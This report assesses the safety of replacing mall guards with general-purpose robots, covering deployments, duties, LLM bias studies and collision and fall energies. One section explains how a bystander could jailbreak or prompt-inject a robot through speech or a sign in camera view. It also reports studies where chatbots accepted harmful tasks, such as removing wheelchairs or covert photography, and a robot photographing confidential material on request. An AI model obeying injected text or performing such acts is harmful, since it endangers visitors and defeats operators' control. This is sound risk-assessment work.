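# Safety risks of replacing human security guards with general-purpose robots in public spaces

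## Guards, patrol robots and general-purpose robots

Security robots are mobile machines that do part of the work of guards in shopping malls, transport terminals, car parks and streets. Most of those now in service are patrol robots, which move along routes, record what happens around them and raise alarms for people to answer. General-purpose robots are a newer kind, often humanoid in shape, that run on large AI models and take instructions in ordinary language. Because they can attempt many different tasks, they might replace guards rather than only assist them. No study has yet measured the effects of replacing all the guards in a mall or station with general-purpose robots, so anyone deciding whether to approve such a plan must rely on related evidence from laboratory attacks, security audits, incident reports and smaller trials.

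### What a mall hires a guard to do

A mall hires guards to protect people and property, but much of a guard's shift has little to do with crime. The guard patrols the building, watches camera screens, checks doors and alarms, answers questions, looks for lost children, gives first aid until an ambulance arrives and leads people out when the fire alarm sounds. If there is trouble, the guard investigates, talks to those involved, asks someone to leave or calls the police.

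In most countries, private guards are not police officers and have few legal powers beyond those of other citizens. Like anyone else, they may typically hold a person they catch committing an offence until the police arrive, and use reasonable force to defend themselves or others. Their other powers come from the property owner, who may set conditions of entry and have guards tell visitors to leave. Some countries grant more powers to guards with a special licence or appointment. Guards generally work, though, by being visible, talking to people and calling for help. A robot replacing them would mostly need to match their ability to notice problems, judge situations and persuade people, and only rarely their strength.

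### How a patrol robot works

The K5, from the Californian company Knightscope, is a well-known patrol robot. It is bullet-shaped, stands about 1.5 metres tall and rolls at roughly 1.5 to 5 kilometres an hour. Mapping software sets a boundary around the site, within which the K5 patrols and recharges without a driver. A laser range finder and an ultrasonic sensor detect obstacles, while video and thermal cameras, radar, an air-quality sensor and a detector for suspicious wireless signals gather data. The K5 alerts the guards when its sensors pick up an abnormal noise or a change in temperature, or when the software matches a face with a list of wanted people. The guards respond through Knightscope's control software.

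Knightscope designed its K5 patrol robot to supplement a security team, not to intervene. Clients who reported less crime mostly credited the deterrent effect of a conspicuous machine, but other clients have cancelled their contracts. The Hong Kong Police Force's first patrol robot has a similar role. It patrols automatically and has a help button that connects the public to officers. The force planned to test it for six months in the departure hall of a border crossing.

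Patrol robots are easier to assess for safety because they can do only a few things. A shopper can press a robot's button, stand in its way or push it over, but cannot talk it into a new task, because its steering does not depend on language. Having so few possible actions also means that the robot can raise an alarm but needs a person to respond to it.

### From a spoken request to a movement

A general-purpose robot runs on a robot foundation model, a large trained model that turns language and camera images into plans or movements, so developers don't write out its tasks in advance. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from a new non-profit organisation, describes one common way to build such a model. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text. They take the least-used tokens in its vocabulary (the units a language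 model reads and writes) and use them to represent robot actions. Then they train the model further on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks by remote control, paired with the camera images and a written description of each task. The resulting model produces action tokens where a chatbot would produce text. Other designs add a separate component to produce the movements.

A mall's security supervisor might tell such a robot, "See why that door is open." The microphone records the sentence, and software passes it to the model as text or sound. The model also receives the current camera images and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the robots. The system prompt is usually the same on every robot in a fleet, meaning all the robots that share an operator, a model, a system prompt, software or a control service. From this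 input, the model has to infer which door the supervisor means and what would count as an answer. It then produces a plan to go to the door, look for something that blocks it, ask anyone standing there, and report back. If the installation has a guardrail, a check separate from the planning model, the guardrail compares the plan with fixed rules, such as a ban on entering a staff corridor, and blocks or alters the plan where it breaks one. The remaining steps become commands for direction, speed and joint positions, which the motors carry out. New camera images arrive as the robot moves, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

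Four parties can put information into this chain: the maker, the operator, the remote operator and the bystander. The remote operator is a person who watches robots from elsewhere and can speak through them, steer them or stop them. A bystander is anyone near the robot who has no authority to instruct it, such as a shopper, a child or a thief.

| Point in the chain | Who can put information in |
|---|---|
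| Training and updates | The maker, through recordings, safety training and new software |
| System prompt, map, permitted tasks | The operator; the maker, where it supplies default settings |
| Microphone | The operator's staff on the spot, and every bystander within earshot |
| Camera | Anyone who can hold up, wear, post or move something in view |
| Plan and guardrail | The maker and the operator, who write the rules; the remote operator, where the system lets that person approve or cancel a plan |
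| Movement | The remote operator, by steering or stopping; a bystander, by blocking or pushing |

A bystander can push or block either a K5 or a general-purpose robot, but a general-purpose robot can also be manipulated through its microphone and camera. A supervisor's request, a stranger's remark and the words on a poster can all reach the model as language, alongside the operator's standing instructions, and the wording alone doesn't prove that the speaker was authorized to give an instruction. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, but training doesn't guarantee that they always will.

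Attackers can exploit this in two ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker may talk to the robot, using a pretext or story that makes the forbidden act seem acceptable. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something that the robot's camera, microphone or text-reading software picks up, and the model mistakes it for a legitimate command. A sheet of paper on a door could therefore change what the robot does next, even if the supervisor who sent the robot there did everything correctly.

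Guardrails are the obvious remedy, but the Physical AI Safety Institute uses the word for safety training and the system prompt as well as for outside filters. Anyone approving a robot should distinguish between these, because safety training and the system prompt depend on the model that an attacker is trying to mislead, whereas an inspector can test an outside filter on its own. The institute also doubts that protections made for chatbots will work on robots. It cites a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, a language model that refuses to give away a user's secrets in text, steered a robot and photographed confidential material on request. One demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, and the institute raises money for research on this problem. Still, it is plausible that safety training on conversations does not cover the same act when a robot performs it with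 a camera and wheels.

Robots also make errors when nobody is attacking them. According to the white paper, published research on current robot foundation models typically reports success on about 80 to 90 per cent of tasks in controlled benchmarks. At least one attempt in ten therefore fails, and a failure can range from freezing to hitting a person. The benchmarks mostly measure handling objects and moving through space, so the figure does not transfer directly to guarding a mall. It still gives reason to doubt that a robot sent to check a door will reliably report back correctly.

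### Where things stood in late 2026

Several Asian cities have put robots on public duty, though published accounts seldom make clear what controls them. The robot on trial at Terminal Bersepadu Selatan, one of Kuala Lumpur's busiest interstate bus hubs, is the easiest to classify. According to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, the wheeled robot started its first public trial there on 19 June, alongside human guards. Its video software looks for unattended bags, smokers, blocked passages, overcrowding and people lying on the ground. When it detects something, it alerts a control-room operator, who assesses the situation, sends the nearest guard and can speak to bystanders through the robot. It also carries a small fire extinguisher, a first-aid kit and a defibrillator. This description comes from the chairman of Soulsec, the company that manages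 security at the terminal, who put the price at about RM150,000 per robot. The chairman mentioned no general model, so on this account it is a patrol robot supervised by a person.

The robot police post in Bantian, part of Shenzhen's Longgang district, is harder to classify because it uses so many kinds of machine. According to a Shenzhen newspaper report, *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026), police there have humanoids, wheeled patrol robots, four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol vehicles. The duties include automatic patrols, recognising abnormal behaviour, searching for missing people and emergency response. The drones fly set routes, while commanders watch live pictures on a large screen and issue orders. 解 and 全 do not mention a language model or say whether the humanoids steer themselves or an officer steers them.

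Film of a humanoid walking down a street does not show whether it can operate without human help. In the first Beijing half marathon for humanoid robots, nearly all the machines needed constant remote control. By April 2026, nearly 40 per cent navigated by themselves, but most still did not, according to People's Daily Online's *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China* (2026). The same doubt applies to the deployment closest to a mall, because the robot stayed outside the building and worked alongside a police officer. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) reports that this humanoid, 1.38 metres tall and weighing 40 kilograms, patrolled in front of a Shenzhen shopping mall in February 2025.

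The fullest description is of the humanoid used at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026, but it is incomplete and biased because it is a press release from the manufacturer. DEEP Robotics (2026) stationed robots 178 centimetres tall at four places around the start area of the race, which had 36,000 runners. The robots patrolled predefined routes, made standard traffic gestures, broadcast warnings and answered questions automatically. When a pedestrian crossed their path, they could stop and wait or go around. If the way became impassable, they ended the patrol and went into standby. In the weeks before the race, the company had tried out remote takeover at a music festival with about 37,000 spectators. It sensibly kept its most extreme obstacle-avoidance tests away from dense crowds, so there is no published evidence on extreme obstacle avoidance in a dense crowd, the hardest case for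 a mall.

The marathon robots followed a fixed program, and a remote operator could take over if needed. It is unclear what produced their answers. DEEP Robotics does not name a model, but China Daily's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025) reported that the city's earlier traffic robot, Hangxing No. 1, would later get a large language model for conversation and directions. If the marathon robots had one too, a bystander could have influenced what they said, though not necessarily where they walked. Press coverage does little to settle the question, because *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) relies largely on the company's statements, and Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China's Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) relies on Zhang's newspaper.

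Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) describes a traffic robot in Wuhu, Anhui province, that uses "large-model algorithms" to identify violations by cyclists and pedestrians, and that can drive to a designated place on command. Recognising a cyclist in the wrong lane is a much narrower task than planning a response to an open-ended request. None of these accounts establishes that a robot foundation model is directing a robot on guard duty among the public.

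### Assisting people or replacing them

Operators mostly present the robots as help for their staff. Soulsec's chairman said the Kuala Lumpur robot should complement guards for now. NDTV Profit (2026) attributes the same position to the Chinese authorities, though its report on Bantian relies partly on social-media posts. At the marathon, police officers still handled every incident that called for human judgement.

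The line between the two is less firm than these statements suggest. In March 2026 a humanoid began directing vehicles at a junction in Longgang with no traffic police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) used the phrase "substituting technology for police manpower" about what appears to be the same machine. The robot stands on a platform and gestures in time with the traffic lights. The police withdrew their officers from a narrow, repetitive task at a fixed spot, which supports using robots for such tasks but is little evidence that they could do a guard's more varied work.

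In Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing, two-legged and four-legged robots now patrol a night market together. An officer there said the biggest change was that they freed up police manpower, according to *浙江上虞公安具身智能警务场景投用* (新华网, 2026), an article by the district's publicity department on the Xinhua news agency's Chinese-language site. The police plan to pair the robots with a "cockpit" from which people can work with them remotely. A mall could make a similar change gradually, because once robots do the patrols, the manager can leave the next guard vacancy unfilled without announcing that robots are replacing guards.

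### The example mall

The company and figures in this example of full replacement are invented. The example mall has 30,000 visitors a day, with six guards on duty by day and two by night. The company runs 40 such malls and plans to replace the guards in each with five general-purpose robots, 200 in all.

Across the 40 malls, the plan would remove 240 guards from duty by day and 80 by night. Those guards differ in training, temperament and experience, while all 200 robots would run the same model with the same system prompt, so a badly worded line in that prompt would be present in every mall at once. The malls together receive 1.2 million visitors a day, any of whom could speak to a robot. If one visitor in 100,000 tried to talk a robot into something harmful (an invented rate, like the other figures here), the company would face twelve attempts a day.

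## Deciding which guard duties a robot could take over

The plan for the example mall is based on head count, with five robots replacing the six guards on duty by day and the two on duty by night. But guards have several duties, and a robot that performs one well may be useless for another. An assessor should list the duties before looking at the robot, then ask what a robot can now do for each duty and who would be harmed if it failed with no guard nearby.

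In August 2025, the management of Le Prestige, a private housing estate in Hong Kong, told residents in a notice about a similar plan to replace five guards with 10 robots and save about HK$1 million a year, according to TVB News' *Private housing estate plans to "employ" robots as security guards* (2025). OECD's *Hong Kong Housing Estate Plans to Replace Security Guards with AI Robots*, an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents, puts the cut at 40 per cent of the security staff. The notice said residents could ask the robots for directions and other information. Some residents worried about other duties, because they thought robots would trip easily and could not catch a thief. Neither source establishes whether the estate went ahead. The estate planned to use two robots for each guard it removed, whereas the example mall would have fewer robots than it now has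 daytime guards.

### What robots can do now, duty by duty

Robots already patrol and report in places such as the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal, and Pittsburgh International Airport is giving newer machines similar work in a six-month trial. Travel Noire's *Pittsburgh Airport Is Testing AI-Powered Robot Dogs To Help Terminal Staff* describes up to four robots that move among waiting passengers. They will measure air quality at first and may later report spills and crowding. Airport staff decide how to respond to each report, and an employee of the software company, Skild AI, watches the robots. If a patrol robot fails on a route that no guard also covers, the likely victim is someone who has collapsed in a back corridor. A robot that rolls past without recognising the person sends no alert, so control room staff have no reason to look.

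Responding to an alarm is harder, because the robot has to reach the right place, work out what happened and tell someone. A robot with a camera saves a guard the walk when the cause is a door left ajar. But if an intruder set off the alarm, a shop worker may be waiting behind a door for help, and a false report that all is well would leave that worker without it.

Conversational robots can give directions. A humanoid called José answers travellers' questions in more than 50 languages at San José Mineta International Airport in California, according to Fox News' *AI robot now helps travelers at San José airport*. In South Korea, a humanoid has started directing cars in a shopping-mall car park, as the broadcaster SBS showed in *"사람 대신 주차 안내"…도심 쇼핑몰에 '첫 출근'* (2026). Software analyses pictures from the ceiling cameras and sends commands to the robot, which tells drivers where to go and asks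 them to stop briefly when pedestrians are moving nearby. The company has planned a three-week trial and hopes to extend the robot's work to security. A wrong direction usually delays a visitor by a few minutes. It can do more harm in an unstated emergency, as when a woman asks for the nearest exit because a man is following her. A guard might notice that she is afraid, but Fox News reports no test of whether José would.

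None of the robots described so far calms disputes. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* quotes Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, as saying that de-escalation needs a human touch. She has a commercial interest in that view, but no published deployment has shown otherwise. A remote operator could speak through the robot and call the police, but if the quarrel became a fight, nobody from the mall would be there to separate the two people, and the weaker one would be at greater risk of injury.

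To stop theft, a robot can film, follow suspects at a distance and raise an alert. Its visible cameras may deter some thieves, though the law professor Andrew Ferguson told Proof News that it is unclear whether robots prevent or solve crimes better than people. For this duty, the assessor should worry more about false alarms than missed thefts, because a shop loses only some goods when a theft is missed, while a false accusation can humiliate an innocent shopper in front of her children or bring the police to her.

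First aid still requires a person. The Kuala Lumpur robot's defibrillator is useful only if someone is there to apply it, and a person whose heart has stopped also needs chest compressions within minutes. If no guard is nearby, only another visitor could give them.

In a fire, the same robot can go to a chosen exit, broadcast instructions and guide people out, according to the security company's chairman in The Straits Times, but the newspaper reports no drill. Some robots also cannot use stairs, including the K5 that New York City tried in a subway station, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*. Failure would most endanger people who cannot follow an announcement or get down the stairs unaided, such as small children, deaf visitors and wheelchair users.

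### The record of patrol robots

Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, searched press reports and contacted contract holders to find out what had happened to security robots. In findings published with 404 Media in 2026, it identified at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had won the most contracts and accounted for most of the cancellations.

San Antonio International Airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month, then declined a one-year lease at $21,000. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and that it did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. Fox News also reported problems with camera focus and with live video and audio. 404 Media dates the trial to 2024, though Futurism implies a later date.

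In May 2026, Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot of a Knightscope robot in a downtown park after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. According to Futurism, the police department spent $128,080 and was due to get $60,533 back, for a net cost of about $67,500. The park may have had little crime to find, and a count of arrests would miss any crime the robot deterred.

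These cases are good evidence that patrol robots have often disappointed their clients, including on patrol and alarms, two duties that the example mall wants to hand over. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Proof News could count only the deployments it found, and a contract can end for reasons unrelated to performance. Salem, Oregon, for example, stopped its three-month trial of parking-garage robots from another maker, Daxbot, for lack of further funding. Proof News also did not compare robot contracts with contracts for human guards, which clients also cancel.

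The record of earlier robots applies only partly to newer machines. A robot foundation model might fix poor communication, since language models are best at conversation, and it might help a robot connect an alarm with a door. It would not fix a blurred camera or a dropped video link. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI systems can perform "miserably" in situations outside their training data, and guards face many such situations in a working day.

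In a more recent livestreamed trial in Shanghai, six AgiBot humanoids served customers, prepared food and restocked shelves in a convenience store for 24 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired as Two Humanoid Workers Fail* (2026). They completed 1,730 tasks, doing work that a K5 could not attempt, but two of the six failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and inventory. The trial is only indirect evidence about guarding, because shop work is more repetitive and the robots did not have to decide whether a stranger was dangerous.

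Knightscope itself has moved towards mixed teams. It bought a national guard company, Event Risk, in 2026, and that November its executives told analysts about a strategy of combining robots with traditional guarding, as Bosch (2026) reported in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*. This is partly a business decision, since Knightscope now sells guard services. Even so, the company with the most security-robot contracts in the Proof News count does not offer its robots as a complete substitute for people.

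### Errors of judgement about people

Guards constantly make small judgements about strangers, such as who looks lost, who needs help and who might be about to steal. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models on such judgements in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. They sent text to the models and analysed the output, without using any robots. University announcements, including King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), nevertheless describe the results as failures of robots.

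Their first experiment used a robotics method in which software gives the model an unfinished sentence and a fixed list of endings. The robot then takes the ending to which the model assigns the highest probability. One sentence cast the model as a security patrol officer who judges people as low, medium or high risk. The researchers varied only the description of the person, by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

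Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high risk" an average probability of about 0.4. The figure was at least 0.5 for Black, Arab, Romani, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others, and the model rated Japanese, British and European people least risky. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "high risk" a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis. Since the sentence said nothing about behaviour, any difference between groups was prejudice. The models had to choose a risk level because the list had no "cannot tell" option, which an operator could add. An operator could also keep words about identity out of the model's input, but this would help less if the robot's model receives camera images, which show much of the same information.

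Prejudice of this kind could affect an evacuation too. When asked to assign rescue priorities, GPT-3.5 tended to give "low" priority to white and able-bodied people, among others. Azeem and colleagues see some merit in this pattern, because marginalised groups often suffer more in disasters. In a burning mall, however, the order of rescue should depend on where people are and whether they can get out by themselves, which a robot can't tell from their skin colour.

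In the second experiment, the researchers described a robot with arms, speech and a vision system to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked them to rate 31 harmful tasks. The chatbots rated how difficult each task was and, in one of the two versions of the questionnaire, also whether it was acceptable. Four of the tasks, including sorting people who enter a secure building into criminals and non-criminals, were impossible to do correctly.

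| Chatbot and model | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible, both versions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

Azeem and colleagues allowed no failures, reasoning that engineers would ground a new aircraft after one critical failure. All four chatbots failed. The feasibility ratings in the middle column are open to dispute, because a robot with arms could carry out many harmful tasks, and rating theft as feasible is not the same as agreeing to steal. The first column is more troubling because it shows harmful tasks that the chatbots accepted without a jailbreak. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. Two rejected sexual predation when the prompt named it but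 accepted a description of such an act, covert photography in a shower room.

Errors of all kinds fell from about a fifth of the tasks to about an eighth when the questionnaire included a question about acceptability. An operator might therefore make the robot somewhat safer by having the model assess whether a task is acceptable before it plans the steps, although the researchers ran each prompt only once per version and did not measure the effect precisely.

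All of these models were out of date by late 2026, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the test on current ones. Newer models may well do better, since Copilot, which ran on the most capable of OpenAI's models in the test, made the fewest errors. However, *AccessEval* (2025) tested somewhat later models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for disability bias in text queries and concluded that larger models alone would not remove it. For the example mall, the practical course is to repeat the security and rescue questions on the exact model and system prompt the company intends to use. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that Azeem wants stricter standards, at least as high as those for a new medical device.

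*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) came closer to testing a guard's work by using real videos from home security cameras. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude were asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. A model sometimes found no crime but still recommended a call. The activity shown and the characteristics of the person and neighbourhood explained only 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in the models' decisions. If a robot guard in a mall made decisions this way, shoppers could hardly know what behaviour would lead it to call the police, and the manager would struggle to explain a call afterwards.

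Software has already wrongly identified people in shops. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. According to the agency's complaint, Rite Aid built a watchlist from tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred, and the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, the system matched a single image more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, and one supplier had expressly declined to vouch for it.

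Most entries on the watchlist included an instruction for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front of their families. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to a statement by Bedoya (2023), one of the agency's commissioners. These are the agency's allegations, and no trial has tested them. Rite Aid agreed to a proposed settlement that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years.

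Even a system far more accurate than Rite Aid's would wrongly flag many people in a large mall. Suppose the example mall's software wrongly matches one visitor in 10,000, and that two people on its watchlist come in each day, both of whom it recognises (invented figures). Among 30,000 visitors, it would raise three false alerts and two correct ones, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Across the 40 malls, 120 innocent people a day would face suspicion.

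### Comparing robots with human guards

The Rite Aid case involved failures by people as well as software, because employees did the searching and accusing. Guards also get tired, lose their tempers and look away from screens. Some injure people they restrain, and some are injured themselves. A fair assessment would compare how often these things happen with how often robots fail. Neither Proof News nor Azeem and colleagues made this comparison, so their findings cannot show whether robots would treat visitors worse than guards do.

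The company that owns the example mall could compile the missing rates from its incident logs, insurance claims and complaints. With 12-hour shifts, its 40 malls use 3,840 guard-hours a day, or about 1.4 million a year. The records should show how often during those hours guards got hurt, hurt someone, wrongly detained someone or missed an alarm.

Proving that robots do better on rare events would still be difficult. Suppose that guards seriously injure a visitor once in a million hours on duty (another invented rate). By a common statistical rule, an event that has not happened in *n* hours has a true rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The company would therefore need about three million robot-hours without a serious injury to show that the robots were no worse. Five robots working around the clock accumulate 43,800 hours a year, so a trial in one mall would take 68 years.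 All 200 robots could do it in under two years, but this would expose 1.2 million visitors a day to the risk that the company wanted to measure. A small trial can therefore reveal frequent mistakes, such as misread alarms, but provides little evidence about rare and serious ones.

Robots have the clearest advantage over human guards in dangerous situations. The chairman of the Kuala Lumpur security company suggests sending the robot to assess an armed robbery. If the robber attacks it, the company loses equipment, but no employee gets hurt. A robot also feels no fear, and its attention does not fade during a long shift. One Le Prestige resident favoured the plan because human emotions and personalities would not affect the robots.

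Robots do not get tired, but they do have to recharge. The robot José runs for about two hours on a charge. If the mall's five robots ran for the same time and also took about two hours to recharge, only two or three would be on duty at a time.

Replacing a guard also removes someone who can give evidence about what happened outside the camera's view, kneel beside an injured child, or refuse an order. If a manager wanted a sick man put out into the cold because he was bothering customers, a guard could object or call an ambulance instead. The Rite Aid employees who carried out their instructions show how limited this protection can be. It depends on guards who know that the software makes mistakes and who can disregard an alert without risking their jobs, and the FTC alleges that Rite Aid's training barely covered false matches. Even so, an employee who walks up to a shopper has a chance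 to see that the face doesn't match, and that chance would be lost if a robot both made the match and confronted the shopper.

### One day and one night in the example mall

The table divides a 12-hour day shift and a 12-hour night shift in the example mall into the duties that guards perform. Six guards work the day shift, for a total of 72 guard-hours, and two work the night shift, for a total of 24. The hours are invented, and a real assessor would replace them with figures from the mall's logs.

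| Duty | Day, guard-hours | Night, guard-hours | What a robot could do | What still needs a person on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol and reporting | 43 | 18 | Follow the route, film, send alerts | Checking what the pictures leave unclear |
| Directions and questions | 14 | 1 | Answer visitors by day and contractors by night | Helping lost children and anyone who seems afraid |
| Answering alarms | 6 | 3 | Arrive first and send pictures | Going in and helping anyone inside |
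| Calming disputes | 4 | 0.5 | Film, call for help, carry a remote operator's voice | Talking to people and separating them |
| Stopping theft | 3 | 0.5 | Film and alert from a distance | Deciding whether to approach someone |
| First aid | 1 | 0.5 | Bring a defibrillator | Giving the aid |
| Evacuation, including drills | 1 | 0.5 | Announce the route and mark an exit | Searching rooms and helping people who cannot leave unaided |

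Patrol and directions, the duties that suit robots best, fill 57 of the 72 guard-hours by day and 19 of the 24 by night, almost four-fifths of each shift. The site would still need more than a fifth of its guards, because the other duties arrive without warning and sometimes together. By day they take 15 guard-hours, more than one guard can work in a 12-hour shift. Two guards sharing them would each be busy five-eighths of the time. If their calls came independently, a shopper who collapsed would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding both busy. With three guards, the chance of finding none free falls to about 7 per cent. In practice, a guard would leave a parking dispute to treat a cardiac arrest, which lowers the risk. But a cardiac arrest can occupy two people, one to give compressions and one to meet the ambulance.

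The night shift suits robots better. The duties that need a person take up five guard-hours, less than half of one guard's shift, and the closed mall holds few people a robot could misjudge: cleaners, contractors and perhaps someone who stayed behind at closing. The remaining danger is to the staff. If the company kept only one of the two night guards and an intruder injured that guard, a robot could raise the alarm, but no colleague would be in the building to help.

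## Estimating how the robot's body could injure people

A robot can injure visitors on a routine patrol even when nobody is attacking it and its model interprets every instruction correctly. The danger then comes from its weight, height, speed and joint strength. An assessor can calculate part of this risk before any trial, but the rest requires physical tests.

### How accidents happen

The most obvious accident is a collision, in which the robot runs into a person or a person runs into the robot. The blow itself may do little harm, but it can knock the person over, and a frail shopper can be hurt more by the fall than by the blow. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an analysis that predicted severe head injuries from such falls.

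A robot can crush someone even at very low speed, by rolling onto a foot or pressing a child against a shop counter. Stopping does not end the harm, because a heavy robot that stops on a foot stays there until it drives off or someone pushes it away.

A two-legged robot can also fall on someone after slipping on a spilled drink, tripping over a bag or losing power. A study group on humanoids at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, named tipping over as the main safety problem, according to the Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review.

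A robot may remain dangerous after it falls if its software keeps running movements meant for a standing robot. In May 2026, a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang, China, tripped seconds into its performance and then kicked out with kung-fu moves while the performers backed away, NDTV reports. NDTV mentions no injuries and does not say who or what was controlling the robot.

Finally, a robot that has stopped or fallen can block an exit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fire door lets 80 people through a minute and the robot blocks half its width. If the flow also halves, 400 people need ten minutes to get out instead of five. In a mall that has replaced its guards, there may be nobody on duty to drag the robot aside.

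### Why a balancing robot has no simple safe stop

A safe stop is a state the robot can enter at any moment without endangering the people around it. A patrol robot on a broad wheeled base comes close to having one, because it can turn off its motors and stand still, provided it is not on someone's foot or in a doorway. A humanoid falls if its motors lose power, because they have to correct its balance constantly.

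The usual emergency stop on a factory machine cuts power immediately. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a supplier to the industry, warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause more danger than the fault that prompted the stop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for such robots, which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

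The robot could instead keep its motors on and stand still, or lower itself to the floor first. Both responses require a charged battery and working joints, sensors and software, and one of these may have failed. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), a humanoid standard system that China adopted in February 2026 requires a "minimum risk condition". If the robot loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation, it must freeze or slowly lower its arms. This is a sensible response to a lost network link, but a humanoid with a dead battery cannot hold itself upright.

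Some makers try to control how their robots fall. In *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics said that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The report doesn't mention any test of this. A vertical collapse would miss people a few steps away, but the robot would still land on a toddler holding its leg.

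Research on robot falls has mostly aimed to protect the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) made a humanoid fall by slipping, losing power and hitting obstacles. Without padding, the robot broke after one or two hard falls, but with soft protectors it survived more than thirty. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller to fall gently, which cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. Padding and gentler landings might also protect a person underneath. But SafeFall's controller sometimes twists the robot and extends an arm to shield its head, and that arm could hit someone nearby. The controller also needs power, so it would not help if the battery failed.

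Other makers use wheels instead of legs. The Californian company Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". This design is probably safer for guarding a mall with lifts and level floors. The assessor should still check that the robot stays upright with its power off, because some wheeled robots also need power to balance.

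### Working out the energy

A moving robot has ½*mv*² joules of kinetic energy, where *m* is its mass in kilograms and *v* is its speed in metres per second. A falling robot releases *mgh* joules of potential energy, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *h* is the distance in metres that its centre of mass drops.

A Knightscope patrol robot at an Ohio shopping centre weighs 420 pounds (190 kilograms) and travels at up to 3 miles an hour (1.34 metres per second), according to Fox News. The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is much lighter. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) cites Futurism for its weight of about 32 kilograms. The drop heights in the table are assumptions, including the G1's centre of mass falling from about 0.7 metres above the floor to about 0.1 metres.

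| Case | Mass | Speed or drop | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot in Ohio, top speed | 190 kg | 1.34 m/s | about 170 J |
| Older, lighter K5 at its typical speed in 2016 | 136 kg | 0.45 m/s | about 14 J |
| Unitree G1 falling over | 32 kg | 0.6 m | about 190 J |
| Neura's humanoid falling over | 80 kg | 0.8 m | about 630 J |

The small humanoid therefore releases slightly more energy by falling over than a patrol robot six times as heavy carries at full speed. An operator can reduce the energy of a collision by slowing the robot down, since halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Slowing a humanoid down does not remove the energy its fall would release, because it has that energy even when standing still.

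### Why energy does not predict the injury

Only part of this energy goes into the person. Suppose the 190-kilogram robot hits a free-standing 11-kilogram toddler, its motors stop driving on impact, and the two move off together. The energy available to deform them is ½*μv*², where *μ* is the product of the two masses divided by their sum, here 10.4 kilograms, which gives about 9 joules. If the robot pins the toddler against a wall instead, nearly all 170 joules can go into the child and the robot's shell, about 18 times as much, and the motors may keep pushing.

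A toddler who is free to move when the robot hits them can also be injured by falling. The collision leaves the child moving at about 1.3 metres per second, probably off balance. A head that drops freely from 0.8 metres hits the floor at about 4 metres per second, roughly three times the robot's top speed.

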